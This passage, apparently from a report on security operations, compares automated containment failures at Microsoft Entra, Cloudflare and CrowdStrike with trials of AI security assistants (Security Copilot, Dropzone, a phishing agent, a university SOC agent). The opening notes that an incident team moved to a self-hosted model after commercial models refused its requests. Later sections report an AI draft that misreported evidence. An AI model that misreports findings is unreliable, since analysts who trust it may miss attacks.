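The team first tried commercial models, but they blocked many of the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own servers. The disclosure doesn't say whether the switch delayed containment. At least part of the reconstruction came after containment had begun, since it used logs that the responders retrieved while they were working to stop the agents.

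After the attack, Hugging Face tightened controls on what can run on its servers and changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Alerts now spend less time in the queue, but a person still decides whether to contain the attack. That process would probably have been fast enough in July, but it would leave little room for error against an attack like the one Sysdig recorded. If the page takes five minutes, the responder needs ten to get to a computer, and investigation and approval take 40 minutes as in the finance case, containment starts after 55 minutes. By then, an attacker who needs less than an hour may already have the database.

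## Responses that hit the wrong target

Containment before review works only if the action usually hits an attacker or someone can quickly undo it when it doesn't. Between July 2024 and April 2025, security measures at three companies cut off large numbers of legitimate users. In one case software acted on false alerts, in another a person disabled the wrong thing, and in the third a faulty detection update crashed the computers it was supposed to protect.

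### Microsoft Entra, April 2025

Many organisations manage employees' accounts with Microsoft Entra ID, which issues refresh tokens that keep users signed in without another password prompt. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been storing some of these tokens in its internal logs, instead of only information about them. It had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, but invalidated them as a precaution. According to the advisory quoted in BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025), invalidating them accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised, which led to automatic lockouts.

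The alerts were labelled "leaked credentials", which normally indicates strong evidence. Microsoft says in its documentation that it collects stolen passwords from criminal forums and other sources, and raises this alert only if one matches a user's current password. It then rates the user as high risk. The April alerts came from invalidating tokens, apparently without any such match, but customers' systems handled them the same way.

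Each customer decides what happens to a high-risk user. *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), from EntraDiff, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists options that include requiring a new password and blocking access. Microsoft caused the false alerts, but customers had authorised the lockouts in advance.

The scale of the lockouts is uncertain because Microsoft referred only to "a small percentage of users" and the other figures come from unverified Reddit posts. BleepingComputer quotes an administrator who said about a third of their company's accounts were locked, and mentions a security provider that reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight. An administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) reported about half a dozen blocked accounts.

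Customers had almost no time to intervene. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account by an administrator who lost access. Their audit log shows that a new Microsoft component for handling leaked credentials appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April and revoked their tokens at 05:01. Microsoft's advisory dates the alerts to the Sunday, which doesn't fit this log. The service health page showed no problem with Entra. Microsoft told some customers who contacted it that the new component was responsible, but told one that there was a regional outage.

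The administrator regained access by resetting their password. Microsoft also told customers they could mark a user as safe. Employees who could not reset their own passwords had to wait for an administrator on a holiday weekend. Microsoft gave no overall recovery time in its public statement. It said it had "mitigated the issue" and promised affected customers a post-incident review, but did not say what it would change.

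### Cloudflare, February 2025

R2 is Cloudflare's file storage service. On 6 February 2025, an operator was handling a routine report of a phishing site stored on R2. The right response was to disable the address or storage area in the report. According to Cloudflare (2025), the operator instead disabled the R2 Gateway, the service that handles every customer's requests to R2.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
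|---|---|
| 08:12 | The operator disables the R2 Gateway |
| 08:14 | All requests to R2 start to fail |
| 08:17 | Critical alerts start |
| 08:42 | Engineers find the cause |
| 08:46 | They try to restore the service, but their repair tool depends on R2 |
| 08:57 | A team with deeper system access starts restoring it |
| 09:13 | R2 recovers |

Cloudflare took half an hour to find the cause and another 31 minutes to undo a single action. The action was easy to reverse in theory, but Cloudflare had no direct control for doing so and the usual tool was not working.

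Customers lost no stored files, but several other Cloudflare services failed because they depended on R2. Cloudflare also lost some of the logs it was delivering to customers, up to 13.6% in the worst-affected jobs. A customer that fed those logs into its SIEM would have had a gap in its own monitoring.

Cloudflare put most of the blame on its systems, although the operator could have prevented the incident by choosing the right target. Its abuse-handling software was not set up to identify internal accounts and block attempts to disable services in them. Cloudflare added that check and temporarily removed the option to disable whole products from the abuse-review screen. When it published its report, it was still working on restricting the more drastic actions to a small group of senior operators. It was also working on two-person approval, which would require a manager or another approved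 person to agree to any action beyond those the system recommends.

These controls suited this particular mistake. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones (2025) describes how R2 failed again six weeks later, for 67 minutes, after engineers made an error unrelated to abuse reports while replacing the service's credentials.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's failure started with an update to its EDR software, not with an alert or a suspected attack. The software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Besides new versions of the software, CrowdStrike sends out detection rules, which let the existing version recognise new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released two rules to gather data on possible new techniques, and one was faulty.

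CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in earlier rules, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the missing value didn't matter. The new rule had a specific condition in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

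An automatic validator had approved the rule because the validator was also built for 21 values. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also relied on a stress test from March and on four earlier rules that had worked. It released new software versions in stages, starting with its own computers, but sent detection rules to everyone at once. Customers could stay on an older version of the software but could not hold back a rule.

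CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had were stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

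CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, stopped the software from reading past the end of the list, and added tests that put a specific condition in every field. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional release stages among the work completed by 6 August.

### What a second reviewer would have seen

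Human approval might have prevented the Cloudflare outage, but it would have done little to prevent the CrowdStrike outage. Whether it would have helped in the Entra case depends on how much the reviewer could see.

| Failure | Second reviewer | Limit on reach | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra | Unlikely to stop one lockout, but might stop a batch | Fewer lockouts | Probably fewer lockouts |
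| Cloudflare | Would probably stop it if the request named the service | Would stop it if the limit counted dependent systems | Poorly suited to removing a phishing site |
| CrowdStrike | Very unlikely to stop it | Amounts to staged release | Far fewer crashes |

An analyst asked to approve a single Entra lockout would have seen a high-risk alert of a type Microsoft describes as verified. The user had no suspicious sign-ins and used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, but neither fact rules out a leak, because a thief may not have tried the password yet. The administrator at Office 365 IT Pros suspected a false positive but still reset their password to be safe. Many analysts would probably have approved the lockout for the same reason.

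Seeing all the alerts together would have made the mistake easier to spot, because a third of a company's employees are unlikely to have their passwords stolen separately and exposed on the same morning. A mass theft was possible, but it would have been worth calling Microsoft before locking everyone out. An approval screen should therefore show how many similar requests have arrived, as well as the evidence for each one.

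A colleague at Cloudflare would probably have refused a request to shut down the R2 Gateway over one phishing site, if the request had made the target obvious. A colleague who saw only an account number could easily have approved the same mistake. Cloudflare planned to require approval only for unusual actions, a sensible compromise because operators could still remove most phishing sites without waiting.

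The faulty CrowdStrike rule would have looked correct to a reviewer. It followed the official format, the validator had passed it, and similar rules had worked for months. A reviewer would have had to compare the format with the software's code to notice that one value was missing. Running the rule on a test computer would have been far more effective, because the computer would have crashed the next time Windows produced the kind of event the rule examined.

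### Limiting how much one action can affect

Unlike approval, a limit on automatic account locks can reduce the damage even if nobody recognises the mistake. Suppose false alerts arrive for 200 of a company's accounts. If the software can lock only 20 before a person has to review the cases, the other 180 users keep their access.

The limit of 20 locked accounts should stay in force until someone lifts it. If it reset every hour, the software could lock 100 accounts over the five hours when Microsoft said the alerts went out. But a strict limit also helps a real attacker. If one had taken over 50 accounts, the software would leave 30 of them open until a person responded. The company could reduce that risk by requiring new passwords for the remaining accounts instead of locking them.

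A limit on the number of targets would not have helped at Cloudflare, because the operator disabled only one service. The limit has to apply to the number of customers or systems that depend on the target. Cloudflare's ban on disabling services in internal accounts is a simple version of this, although it works only if the software can identify which accounts are internal. The company therefore also began changing how it creates internal accounts, so that protection would no longer depend on staff labelling each one correctly.

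An organisation also needs to be able to undo the action without relying on anything the action might disable. Cloudflare's repair tool did not meet this requirement, and neither did CrowdStrike's update system for computers that could not stay running. A later post in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* series reports that the company has built backup access routes for 18 important services. More than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

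### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a company applies a change to a small group of computers first, checks for problems, then extends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had first sent its rule to one in a thousand of the computers that eventually crashed, about 8,500 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. If it had started with its own computers, as it did for new software versions, it would probably have found the fault before any customer did.

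Microsoft could similarly have invalidated the tokens in batches. The effect appeared at Office 365 IT Pros within about a minute, so even a short pause after the first batch might have revealed the false alerts. However, Microsoft would have had to watch what happened in customers' systems, because a check that the tokens no longer worked would have shown only that the operation was going to plan.

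A staged release delays protection for the customers in the last group. With three ten-minute pauses, they would get a new detection rule half an hour late. That delay hardly matters for a rule that only gathers data, like CrowdStrike's, but it could matter a great deal if attackers are already exploiting a new vulnerability.

In December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage while trying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The outage happened because Cloudflare changed one of its security tools everywhere at once. According to the company's *Code Orange* (2025), this affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In November, an automatic update to its bot-detection system had caused a longer outage, of about two hours and ten minutes.

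Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". By 2026 it was releasing most of its internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and reversal. For one of its systems, Cloudflare sends changes first to non-paying customers, who therefore take more of the risk. No person has to approve each stage, because the software stops and reverses the release if error rates rise. This works well for crashes and failed requests, which are easy to measure, but a rule that wrongly locks out a few employees may not change any error rate the vendor monitors.

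### Why famous failures don't give an error rate

These three cases cannot show how often automatic containment hits the wrong target. They are well known because they affected so many people, whereas a SOC that wrongly isolates one laptop has little reason to report it publicly. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many actions were correct. Only the Entra case involved automatic responses to alerts, and Microsoft's documentation gives no error rate for the leaked-credential detection.

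To count its own wrongful containments, a SOC would need to record whether each alert was real separately from how the user regained access. When the administrator at Office 365 IT Pros reset their password after a false alert, Entra treated the problem as fixed. If a SOC counted only users whom administrators had marked as safe, it would miss this case and might treat the account as a real compromise.

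Even an accurate error rate may not show how bad the worst days are. If software locks 10,000 accounts a year and 1% of the lockouts are wrong, that makes 100 mistakes. Spread evenly, they give the help desk about two a week to correct. If all 100 happen on one Saturday morning, the rate is the same, but some of those employees may be locked out until Monday.

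## Security Copilot: measuring an assistant when the analyst decides

An organisation that worries about wrongful containment can leave every response to people and try to help them work faster. Microsoft sells an AI assistant for this, Security Copilot, which it released in April 2024 as Copilot for Security. It uses a language model to summarise incidents, explain scripts and suggest responses inside Microsoft's security tools, but the analyst decides what to do.

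Microsoft's researchers have run several studies of Security Copilot, and people usually worked faster with it. But in most of these studies a person made the decision with or without the assistant, so the results show how much time the assistant saves but not how much time human approval adds.

### A trial with two staged attacks

In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 147 security professionals and 149 novices. The professionals came through a staffing agency that serves large companies, including Microsoft, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience. The novices had basic IT skills.

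Everyone worked in a Defender XDR system built for the experiment, which contained traces of a ransomware attack and of a fraud in which an attacker sent emails from a stolen mailbox. The researchers gave a random half of each group access to Copilot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of the incident.

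These are the professionals' results:

| Task | Score with Copilot | Score without | Time with Copilot, at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | 3.97 of 5 | 3.54 of 5 | 10.1% less (not significant) |
| Incident report | 3.13 of 5 | 3.15 of 5 | 20.5% less |
| Choosing a response | 2.97 of 5 | 2.95 of 5 | 26.3% more |
| Written summary | 6.95 of 15 key facts | 4.67 of 15 key facts | 46.2% less |
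| Overall | 9.74 of 15 (questions only) | 9.07 of 15 (questions only) | 23.1% less |

Copilot slowed the professionals down on only one task, choosing a response, which is also the task closest to containment. It didn't make their answers noticeably better. Edelman and colleagues attribute the delay to Copilot's loading time, often more than 20 seconds, which mattered more here because this was by far the shortest task. On a task that normally takes 80 seconds, a 20-second wait adds 25%. The same wait would hardly matter in a SOC where alerts spend 40 minutes in the queue.

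Novices gained much more on the response questions, scoring 3.87 with Copilot and 2.70 without. If both groups answered the same questions, novices with Copilot did better than the professionals did with or without it. This odd result suggests that the test made little use of the professionals' experience, since they had none of their usual tools, for example. The researchers also acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot can do, whereas a real analyst first has to work out what needs investigating.

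When Microsoft (2024) announced the product's general release, it claimed that the two groups' results showed gains for people at every level of experience. The claim is true of the overall scores but not of every task.

The summary results need the most caution. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing rather than the analyst's understanding. Another language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained. The researchers did not instruct it to check for unsupported claims, so invented details would not have lowered a summary's score. Such details are a risk, since Kramer and colleagues found factual errors in AI-written incident summaries.

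### What "faster at equal accuracy" means

Comparing raw times would have biased the result against Copilot, because a person can finish quickly by giving up and guessing. Edelman and colleagues therefore estimated how long the group without Copilot would have needed to match the Copilot group's score.

Suppose people without Copilot average 9 points in 40 minutes, and within that group each extra point goes with another 5 minutes of work. People with Copilot average 10 points in 36 minutes. The raw saving is 4 minutes, or 10%. But the method predicts that the first group would need 45 minutes to reach 10 points, so the adjusted saving is 9 minutes, or 20%.

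This is reasonable if spending more time improves accuracy, but sometimes it doesn't. In a later Copilot trial that used the same method, people without the assistant who spent longer on multiple-choice questions tended to score lower. The researchers suggested that those who knew the answer replied at once, while the others searched for it without much success.

The adjustment can make a large difference. Adjusted for equal accuracy, the novices were 25.9% faster with Copilot, but the unadjusted difference was only about 5 minutes, partly because many of those without it gave up. Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes. A SOC that asks its analysts how much time a new tool saves could get a similarly inflated answer.

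### Trials with IT administrators

Bono and Xu (2024) describe the later trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*. They hired 181 freelancers and found that Copilot users were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time at equal accuracy. Participants had to work out why users could not sign in and which policies were causing problems on a device, but they did not have to decide whether an attack was in progress or whether to disconnect a machine. More than half had no more than a year's experience of managing devices.

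The average combines very different results for different tasks. Copilot users spent 61% less time on written answers, which required combining information from several places, but 25% more time on multiple-choice questions. Most of the extra time went on the first multiple-choice question, perhaps because people were still learning to use Copilot for them. With that question excluded, the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that an assistant will save more time during an investigation than at a final yes-or-no approval, unless the approver has to investigate the case again.

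Microsoft has since tested an AI agent that recommends rules for who can sign in and under what conditions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes a trial with 162 identity administrators, about half of whom had the agent. Those with the agent scored 48% higher and, at equal accuracy, took 43% less time. One task was to plan the staged release of a new rule, which might have limited the Entra lockouts. Administrators with the agent produced better plans in 37% less time. The researchers did not measure whether people relied on the agent too much, so the trial does not show how well administrators would catch a bad recommendation.

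### Real incidents at 89 organisations

Staged attacks can't show whether an assistant helps in a working SOC, where analysts face interruptions and unfamiliar cases. In November 2024, Microsoft researchers published a study of 95,522 real incidents, comparing 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time rather than levels, so an organisation that has always been fast does not make Copilot look more effective. Suppose the average resolution time falls by 30 minutes at organisations that adopt Copilot and by 10 minutes at the others. The researchers would assume that adopters would also have improved by 10 minutes without Copilot, and attribute the other 20 to the product.

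By this measure, resolution time was 3% higher in the first month after adoption, 13% lower in the second and 30% lower in the third. Only the third month's change was statistically significant, and only just, with a p-value of .0487 against the usual limit of .05. If the researchers estimated the change on a logarithmic scale, that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of less than 1% to one of about 51%.

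The number of incidents makes the result look more precise than it is. Copilot adoption varied by organisation rather than by incident, and incidents at the same organisation share staff and procedures. The researchers also tested for an effect in each of three months. If Copilot had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 14% chance of at least one significant result. However, if analysts need time to learn a tool, we would expect its benefit to grow each month.

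A more serious problem is that organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot. One might buy Copilot, hire two analysts and rewrite its playbooks in the same quarter, as part of a wider effort to improve its SOC. The estimated effect of Copilot would then include any improvement from the new analysts and playbooks. Matching similar organisations doesn't solve this unless the researchers can see those other changes, and they acknowledge that unobserved differences prevent them from establishing cause and effect.

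### What the clock left out

The study measured time from when an analyst opened an incident, so it excluded time in the queue. If nobody at Capita opened the alert until the SOC quarantined the laptop, this measure would have excluded nearly all of the 58 hours. A SOC could resolve incidents 30% faster by this measure and still leave the next one unopened for two days.

The researchers also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. This removes tickets that someone forgot to close, but can also remove long and serious investigations. The cut-off could bias the result in either direction. If Copilot shortened a 14-hour investigation to 11 hours, the case would enter the sample and raise the average resolution time for adopters. If a misleading summary lengthened an 11-hour investigation to 14, the case would drop out and lower the average.

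Faster resolution also doesn't necessarily mean faster containment. By the study's measure, the finance case would have taken 380 minutes to resolve, so a 30% reduction would save 114 minutes. If the team saved all of that time after isolating the laptop, by rebuilding it and writing the report faster, the attacker would still have had as long as before.

Microsoft nevertheless says in its marketing that the 30% reduction enables "faster threat containment". That may be true at some organisations, but the researchers did not measure how quickly threats were contained. They also did not measure whether analysts reached the right conclusion, and quickly dismissing a real attack lowers the average resolution time too.

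*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of 378 adopters, addressed accuracy indirectly by counting how often someone reopened an incident after an analyst had closed it. Reopenings fell by 68% in the main analysis. Without one of the researchers' data filters, the fall was 19% and not statistically significant, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which records they included.

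Even a reliable fall in reopenings would be weak evidence of better decisions. Analysts reopen a wrongly closed incident only if someone notices the mistake. An assistant that writes a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict could reduce reopenings by discouraging colleagues from looking again.

The researchers also found fewer alerts per incident after adoption. Microsoft's marketing puts the reduction at 23% and presents it as a sign that analysts stop threats earlier. An attacker stopped sooner should set off fewer alerts. But the number would also fall, without analysts stopping threats any earlier, if an organisation turned off a noisy detection rule or its software began grouping alerts differently.

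### A trial of Dropzone AI

Like Microsoft, Dropzone AI has a randomised trial of its product. Its software investigates alerts and presents the findings to an analyst. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, tested the software with 148 people in July and August 2025.

According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), participants worked in SOC and incident-response roles. A randomly chosen group used Dropzone, while the others used two conventional security tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. Everyone investigated two alerts that supposedly needed human judgement. One concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other concerned failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying passwords stolen from other websites.

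Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reports these differences in favour of the Dropzone group:

| Alert | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage access | 45% faster | 22% higher |
| Failed logins | 61% faster | 29% higher |

Graders compared each answer with a model answer written by experts, which is a better test than asking people whether the tool helped. But the announcement gives only percentages, not the underlying times or scores. A 22% improvement could take a group from 40% to 49% or from 80% to 98%, which a SOC manager would judge very differently.

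In the finance case, cutting investigation time by 45–61% would bring containment forward by only 7 to 9 minutes out of 81, unless faster investigations also shortened the queue.

The Alliance also says that analysts with AI resisted fatigue better. From the first alert to the second, the level of detail in reports fell by 27% in the group without AI, while the Dropzone group maintained or slightly increased theirs. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* treats written depth as one sign of a thorough investigation. But two investigations are much less work than a normal shift, and the group without AI may have written less because typing up a second report was tedious. Software that drafts findings also makes long reports easy to produce, and a longer report isn't necessarily a better one.

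Dropzone had an interest in the result. The Alliance says that the company supported the project as a corporate member but did not influence its content, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone AI (2025) describes the research as released "in partnership" with the Alliance, but also calls it independent. Random assignment makes the comparison more credible than a customer testimonial, but the sponsor could still have influenced which product, alerts and comparison tools the trial used.

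Trials without a vendor are harder to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment to test how 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners respond to different ways of showing a model's confidence. The researchers left it for future work because they had limited resources and needed ethics approval. Vendors may produce so much of the evidence partly because they already have the test system and the money to pay participants. Ndichu and colleagues conclude from their wider survey that the research does not yet support letting AI make security-critical decisions by itself.

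### When the AI's verdict is wrong

To isolate the effect of human validation, researchers would have to randomly assign each containment action the software proposes to either immediate execution or analyst approval. They could then compare how long attackers kept access and how many harmless machines went offline. The trials of Copilot and Dropzone instead gave one group of decision-makers more help than another.

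Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent, part of Security Copilot, comes closest to testing human review itself. The agent sorts suspicious emails that employees have reported. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts to judge 25 emails each. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know an agent had produced it.

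The agent had classified all 93 emails in Microsoft's collection correctly, so Microsoft planted mistakes in its verdicts. Each analyst's queue contained five malicious emails, one of which carried a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible reason for it. One harmless email carried a false verdict of "malicious". Because one of the five malicious emails was marked as harmless, the agent's detection rate in the trial was 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples.

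Analysts who saw the verdicts took 50.5 minutes to work through the whole queue, compared with 56.9 for those without AI. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) The 11% difference was not statistically significant. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent more time on malicious emails, but offset this by spending less on harmless ones.

Analysts using the agent were also much more likely to miss a planted malicious email that it had wrongly labelled "not malicious". Of these analysts, 46% accepted the email as harmless, compared with 17% of those who judged it unaided. These professional analysts showed clear automation bias even though Microsoft had told them that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

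By contrast, when the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, which was not significantly more than the 48% of analysts without AI who made the same mistake. Microsoft takes this as evidence that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, but analysts still rejected only about half of the planted false alarms.

Microsoft's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The calculation behind that figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts read only the emails it flags. With the planted mistakes and 20% of emails malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both calculations, about 83% of the gain comes from analysts no longer reading some emails, and much less comes from the agent helping them check the rest.

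The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of what that check is worth. Analysts with the agent recognised 88% of the malicious emails it had flagged, and 54% of those it had wrongly cleared:

| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught, of 5 | Analyst time for 25 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review only the emails the agent flags | 3.5 (70%) | About 14 minutes |
| Analysts review every email and see the verdicts | 4.1 (81%) | About 50 minutes |
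| Analysts work without AI | 3.9 (79%) | About 57 minutes |

Reviewing the emails that the agent has cleared takes another 36 minutes and finds malicious emails at a rate of one every 67 minutes, compared with one every four minutes for the flagged emails. Microsoft concludes that analysts should skip the cleared emails, because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. This is probably right for a team that can't keep up with its queue. But skipping them lowers detection by eleven percentage points, and a single missed email can start a ransomware attack.

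Hiding the verdict might make the second check more effective. Analysts without AI caught 83% of the emails that the agent would have wrongly cleared, and spent about 2.4 minutes on each harmless email, compared with 1.8 minutes with AI. At that rate, reviewing the 20 cleared emails would take 48 minutes and catch one malicious email for every 58 minutes of work, slightly better than when analysts see the verdicts. It would also produce more false alarms, because analysts without AI wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 14% for those who saw its verdicts. A SOC could limit the false alarms by giving a second analyst only a random sample of the closed emails, without the agent's verdicts. The sample would miss most individual mistakes, but the SOC could use it to estimate how often the agent was making them.

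## A university SOC, 2025–2026: what analysts kept from an AI's investigations

In Microsoft's phishing trial, the researchers knew which of the agent's verdicts were wrong because they had planted the errors. A working SOC has no list of known errors, but it has a record of what analysts do with an AI's findings. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) compared the reports drafted by an AI agent, the Companion, with the reports analysts eventually filed. They built the Companion during 14 months in the SOC of a large university.

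The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, along with two full-time analysts and two managers. Two doctoral students joined as Tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts. In an earlier workshop paper, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou described analysts handling many similar alerts and moving by hand between tools that each held part of the information they needed. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting. They spent a small fraction of the time deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion, so the researchers automated the evidence gathering and left the decision to people.

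### An alert about a tunnel

On 6 July 2026, the SOC received an alert that a computer on the university's network had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel. A tunnel makes a computer reachable from the internet when its network would normally hide it. A student might use one to share a project running on a laptop, but attackers also use them to control infected machines. The alert included the name of a hacking group that does this and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic was legitimate.

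An analyst starts an investigation by giving the Companion the ticket number. A language model then chooses one lookup at a time, using each result to decide on the next. For an alert like this, the usual sequence is:

1. It checks the outside address against threat-intelligence services.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal address that made the connection.
3. It finds out which device was using that internal address at the time.
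4. It looks up the device's registered owner.
5. It drafts a report with an assessment, a recommendation and supporting evidence.

All of the Companion's tools are read-only, so a bad investigation can waste an analyst's time but can't disconnect anyone. The model runs on a computer inside the SOC, which keeps names and internal addresses on the university's network. The analyst reads the draft, asks for more evidence if necessary and writes the closing report. The ticket stays open until the analyst closes it, so the analyst is in the loop.

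Banstola and colleagues do not give the outcome of this ticket, but they describe 15 tickets with the same kind of alert. The Companion rated all 15 uncertain, and analysts closed them all as benign. The analysts knew that students often set up tunnels, which the Companion could not have learned from any of its tools. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. One manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

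Local knowledge of this kind is evidence against an attack but doesn't rule one out. If one tunnel in 20 were malicious, a set of 15 would still contain none 46% of the time. If an analyst told the Companion that tunnels are normal at the university, it would probably stop rating them uncertain, but it might also clear an attacker's tunnel unless the instruction distinguished a student's laptop from, say, a payroll server.

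### Accepting evidence, a verdict or a recommendation

The researchers analysed 108 tickets from between 29 April and 31 July 2026, leaving out those they had worked on themselves. Six analysts, all with at least six months' experience in the SOC, used the Companion in that period, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so cases that suited it may be more common in the sample than in the ordinary queue.

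| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

The 91% is generous because it includes 63 reports that used only part of the draft. Analysts filed the draft essentially word for word in 35 cases (32%).

An analyst needs different knowledge to judge each part of a draft. They can check a piece of evidence, such as which laptop made a connection, against the system that recorded it. To judge the verdict, they also need to know how often such connections are harmless, which determines *p*, the probability of a real attack in the earlier threshold formula. To judge the recommendation, they need to know what harm could come from acting wrongly or waiting. An analyst can therefore accept all the evidence about a laptop, agree that it may be compromised, and still decide not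 to disconnect it.

Analysts removed the recommended action from 34 reports and recorded that no action was needed. They usually kept the rest of the draft. These reports had a median score of 94.2% on the researchers' measure of text similarity, compared with 97.2% for reports that kept the recommendation.

The 69% figure overstates how successful the recommendations were because it includes 38 drafts in which the Companion rated the alert benign and recommended nothing. Analysts struck the recommendations from 34 of the other 70 drafts, or 49%. In two of those 34 cases, the action was unnecessary because the user's account was already disabled or the traffic already blocked.

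Human review only made the Companion's recommendations milder, since no analyst added an action or made one stronger. The researchers did not have anyone independently re-examine the tickets, so the study can't show whether striking 34 actions was valuable because they would have disrupted harmless machines, or harmful because any of them would have stopped an attacker.

### The seven outright disagreements

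The study's counts imply the following breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In seven tickets, the Companion rated the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. The detection rule existed because some password-stealing malware uses such websites, and the alert included a link to a known sample of that malware as background. The Companion looked up the sample and reported it as if it were on the computer, although the same draft stated that a search of the machine had found no matching activity.

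The researchers regard the other six as matters of judgement. Five concerned how much an address's clean reputation should count against a detection rule that had identified its traffic as malicious. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic from a large cloud provider's address. The Companion treated the traffic as an attack, while the analyst closed the ticket as benign because nothing had got through.

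Both could be right, because someone may well have attempted an attack that required no response. Hospital C's security provider reasoned similarly about its Cobalt Strike alerts in the HSE attack, but that malware was already on the hospital's systems, whereas the university's firewall had kept this traffic out. A ticketing system that recorded the verdict separately from the need for action would make such disagreements easier to interpret.

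### Why analysts kept a draft or started again

The similarity score compares the words in the draft with those in the closing report, regardless of their order. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it contains the same addresses and device names. The score was at least 95% for 59 tickets and below 75% for 28, with only 21 in between.

Banstola and colleagues describe the choice as nearly binary, but they did not test the reasons for it. One likely reason is that repairing a bad draft takes almost as long as replacing it, because an analyst who has worked out which sentences are sound already knows enough to write the report. A wrong verdict can also affect the whole text, since the AI selects and explains evidence to support it. When the two verdicts conflicted outright, median similarity fell to 67.9%.

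Analysts rarely tried to correct the Companion in conversation. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets, for example to ask for raw data or point out a step it had missed. They then discarded the draft text on 24% of those tickets, compared with 7% of the others. Analysts probably had more to say about bad drafts, so this doesn't show that the conversations were useless.

They had more success changing its standing instructions, which set the order of the investigation and the layout of the report. Median similarity was 69.8% with the original instructions and 98.2% with instructions that analysts had written themselves. Drafts scored 94.2% with a version in which the researchers had changed only the report's layout. The groups differed in other ways, including who handled the tickets and when. Still, a draft can evidently become much more reusable without any improvement in the investigation.

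### What checking costs

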